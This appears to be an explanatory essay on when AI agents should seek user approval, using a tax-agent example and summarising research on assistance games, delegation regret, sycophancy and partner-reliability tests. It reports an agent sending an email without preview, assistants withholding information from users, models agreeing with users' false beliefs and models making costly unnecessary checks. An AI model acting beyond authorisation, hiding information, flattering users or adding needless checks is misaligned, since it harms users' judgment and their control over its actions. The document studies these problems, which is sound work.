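The worst outcome is a crash, which happens when the newer code runs on the older system. If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code the agent has. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative. On version 2.0 she should approve, because the average of −1 and 5 is positive. This policy yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

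The agent can do better by running the older code without asking and waiting for the user only when it has the newer code. The older code does little harm on the wrong system, and waiting with the newer code lets the user prevent the crash. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the agent and the user shared everything they knew, they would run the code only when it matched the system, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

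The information in the agent's request therefore matters as much as whether the agent waits. The payoff is 1 if the agent always asks "Shall I run the code?" and 2 if it always names the version the code works on, as in "This code works only on version 2.0. Shall I run it?" This is another reason for a tax agent to list the facts and assumptions behind a return when it asks the owner to approve it.

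Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss, even if it doesn't know everything about the situation. If the agent could tell the owner all it knew, it could leave every decision to her, and if she could tell it all she knew, it would never need to wait for her. This resembles the case for deferring to a better-informed party, but it also assumes that whoever decides makes the best possible use of the information. The owner can't absorb the whole tax code, so in practice she gains more by telling the agent her facts than by trying to learn what it knows.

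### Can a better-informed user get less say?

Garber and colleagues show that an agent should not always wait more often for a user who knows more. In a second example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the agent has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

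Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. Under the best policy, the agent always waits and she approves only if she has version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the agent still always waited for her approval, she would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 1.1, where code B gains more than code A loses. With code A, she would therefore block the good outcome on version 1.0 and allow the bad one on version 1.1. The agent should therefore run code A without asking and wait only with code B. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6, or about 1.33, although the user makes fewer decisions.

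The extra information helps both sides here, as it always does when they both play as well as possible. But a user may fail to draw inferences from being asked, such as that the agent must have code B. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a user more information can lower the payoff.

The game assumes that the user and agent want the same outcome, that the user is rational and that giving approval takes no effort. It lasts one round, and both sides know the rules. Changing these assumptions changes the results in the file example. If each request took attention worth 0.6, explaining the code and asking every time would yield 1.4. Running the older code and asking only about the newer code would yield 1.45, because it needs half as many requests. If the user approved everything without reading it, as some software developers do with agents' plans, always waiting for approval would yield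 0.5, the same as never asking.

An assistant that wants exactly what the user wants can sometimes do better by hiding information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) identifies three situations where this happens. The assistant might hide information to signal what it knows, to learn her preferences from how she then chooses, or because she makes more mistakes when she sees everything.

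The second reason no longer applies if the person can tell the assistant what she wants. Emmons and colleagues also prove that the person and the assistant can always achieve the best result without the assistant's overall policy reducing her information, though she may have to send information to the assistant through an unnatural code. A short summary that leaves out minor lines could help the shop owner, but she could not easily tell it from one that left out the agent's doubtful choices, so she needs a way to see what was left out.

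### When an agent does more than the user would have authorised

People may want to approve an action beforehand even if the agent does it well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. They use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts an agent's work but is unhappy that it acted without authorisation.

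In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. On a scale of 1 to 5, students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students described the lack of confirmation as a risk.

One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still wanted a chance to review it, explaining that "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". A question might not bring out this kind of private information, because people often recognise what is missing only when they see a draft.

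Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted more control because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. High stakes alone did not have this effect. When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, students' wish to give approval averaged only 2.40. But the agent only gave advice in that task, and the students could check the file before acting. The study therefore can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of the agent acting rather than advising.

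The quality of the work also varied across tasks. Students rated the email's success at 3.70, the lowest of the five, so some of their unease may have come from the email itself. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the documents and email account were made up for the study. The results still support having an agent show its owner a draft before it files a tax return or writes to a bank, even if the owner has already told it to go ahead.

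Such a rule doesn't need to cover everything. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file, but the agent only needed to tell them. Asking permission for every file would take attention the user needs for the email.

### What if the user is wrong?

An agent can also give too much weight to what a user tells it. The owner's word is strong evidence of how she used the van, but her opinion on whether the rules allow a deduction may be worth little. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a deduction is allowed, and she says she believes it is. If owners believe a deduction is allowed in 60% of cases where it is and 40% of cases where it isn't, her opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the probability should rise to about 27%. If the agent raises it to 70% because she sounds sure, it is deferring to her more than her opinion justifies.

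Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) measures it by treating the user's stated belief as evidence and comparing the model's response with what Bayesian updating would produce. It also tests whether the model shifts further when the belief is the user's than when it is a third party's. A larger shift towards the user's belief suggests flattery, unless the model has reason to think the user knows more than the third party.

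*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites several 2025 experiments on models that are now old. In one, when users simply stated a wrong belief, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In another, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. People in other experiments rated sycophantic replies as better, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an agent is deferring to them.

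An agent that gives way harms the user's judgment as well as its own work, because its agreement looks like independent support. Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In their analysis, she forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence d₀ and tells the agent. The agent replies with an example d₁ of the kind she would expect if her hypothesis were true. She treats it as an example drawn from the real world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have chosen and the examples she might see, her new probability for any hypothesis h is the same as her old one:

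E[P(h | d₀, d₁)] = P(h | d₀).

Suppose owners think there is a 50% chance that the IRS usually allows a certain deduction. Half of them suggest to their agents that it does, and the other half suggest that it doesn't. The IRS approves the deduction in 80% of real cases if it usually allows it, and in 20% if it doesn't. An agent that echoes the first group shows them approvals 80% of the time, whether or not the IRS usually allows the deduction. One approval raises an owner's estimate of that chance from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The second group sees mostly refusals and becomes just as sure of the opposite. The average estimate across all owners is still 50%, so they have become more confident without learning anything about the IRS.

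Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers by talking to GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and the chatbot gave them another example that fitted the rule.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
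|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the group that saw random numbers, which may exaggerate that group's success, but the gap is large. Random numbers also worked better than deliberate contradiction, so having the agent argue with the owner is not the best remedy for its agreeing with her. She could instead ask how the rules treat vans used for both business and errands, without saying which answer she hopes for.

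An agent can also reinforce a user's false belief while saying only true things. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between an ideally rational user and a chatbot that tended to choose whichever reply best supported the user's latest opinion. When the chatbot did so every time and could invent facts, half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim within 100 rounds. When it could only choose among true facts, this still happened, but less often.

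In each round of the simulation, the chatbot chose between two facts, each with a 40% chance of favouring the false claim. A chatbot that picked one at random would support the false claim 40% of the time. One that looked for support would find it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), because only one of the two facts had to favour the claim. A user who did not know about this selection would tend to move further from the truth. Chandra and colleagues found that users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled less often, but some still were. The simulation does not show how often real people are misled this way.

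### Do agents weigh unreliable partners well?

An agent has to work out how reliable a user is and when to check what she tells it, so that it neither ignores nor flatters her. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios with unreliable, simulated partners. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, pay for a check or do the work itself. The rules, costs and probabilities were all stated, so the researchers could calculate the best choice.

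GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other models ranged from 56.5% to 81.5%, with GPT-6 Luna at 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 62.3%. They usually changed their behaviour after seeing a partner succeed or fail, but often chose a response that was too expensive. For example, after a partner failed, two models paid for a guarantee when a cheaper contract that rewarded good performance would have been better.

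Many models also made checks they did not need. Claude Sonnet 5 checked at the start in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it was best not to, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary checks had no value even before counting their cost, because no result could have led to a better decision. In another case, six of the seven models made a check that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. A tax agent that did this might ask the owner for receipts that could not change her return.

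Some models failed to learn about their partners through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, it was worth accepting a slightly higher cost at first to find out how good a partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol did this every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Yet Sonnet bought an explicit check in all seven scenarios where one offered similar information.

In a smaller set of scenarios, telling the models exactly how likely their partners were to be reliable corrected four of GPT-6 Luna's six errors but caused three new ones. It corrected six of Claude Haiku 4.5's eight errors but caused five new ones. Chu and Huang therefore treat estimating a partner's reliability and choosing what to do about it as separate skills.

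A real agent has to manage both without being told how often the shop owner misremembers a payment or overstates her business mileage. It could compare a few of her statements with her bank records, starting with the ones that would change her tax the most. If she is right about the payments it checks, that is some evidence that she is right about her other payments, but much weaker evidence that she is right about her mileage, which the bank doesn't record.
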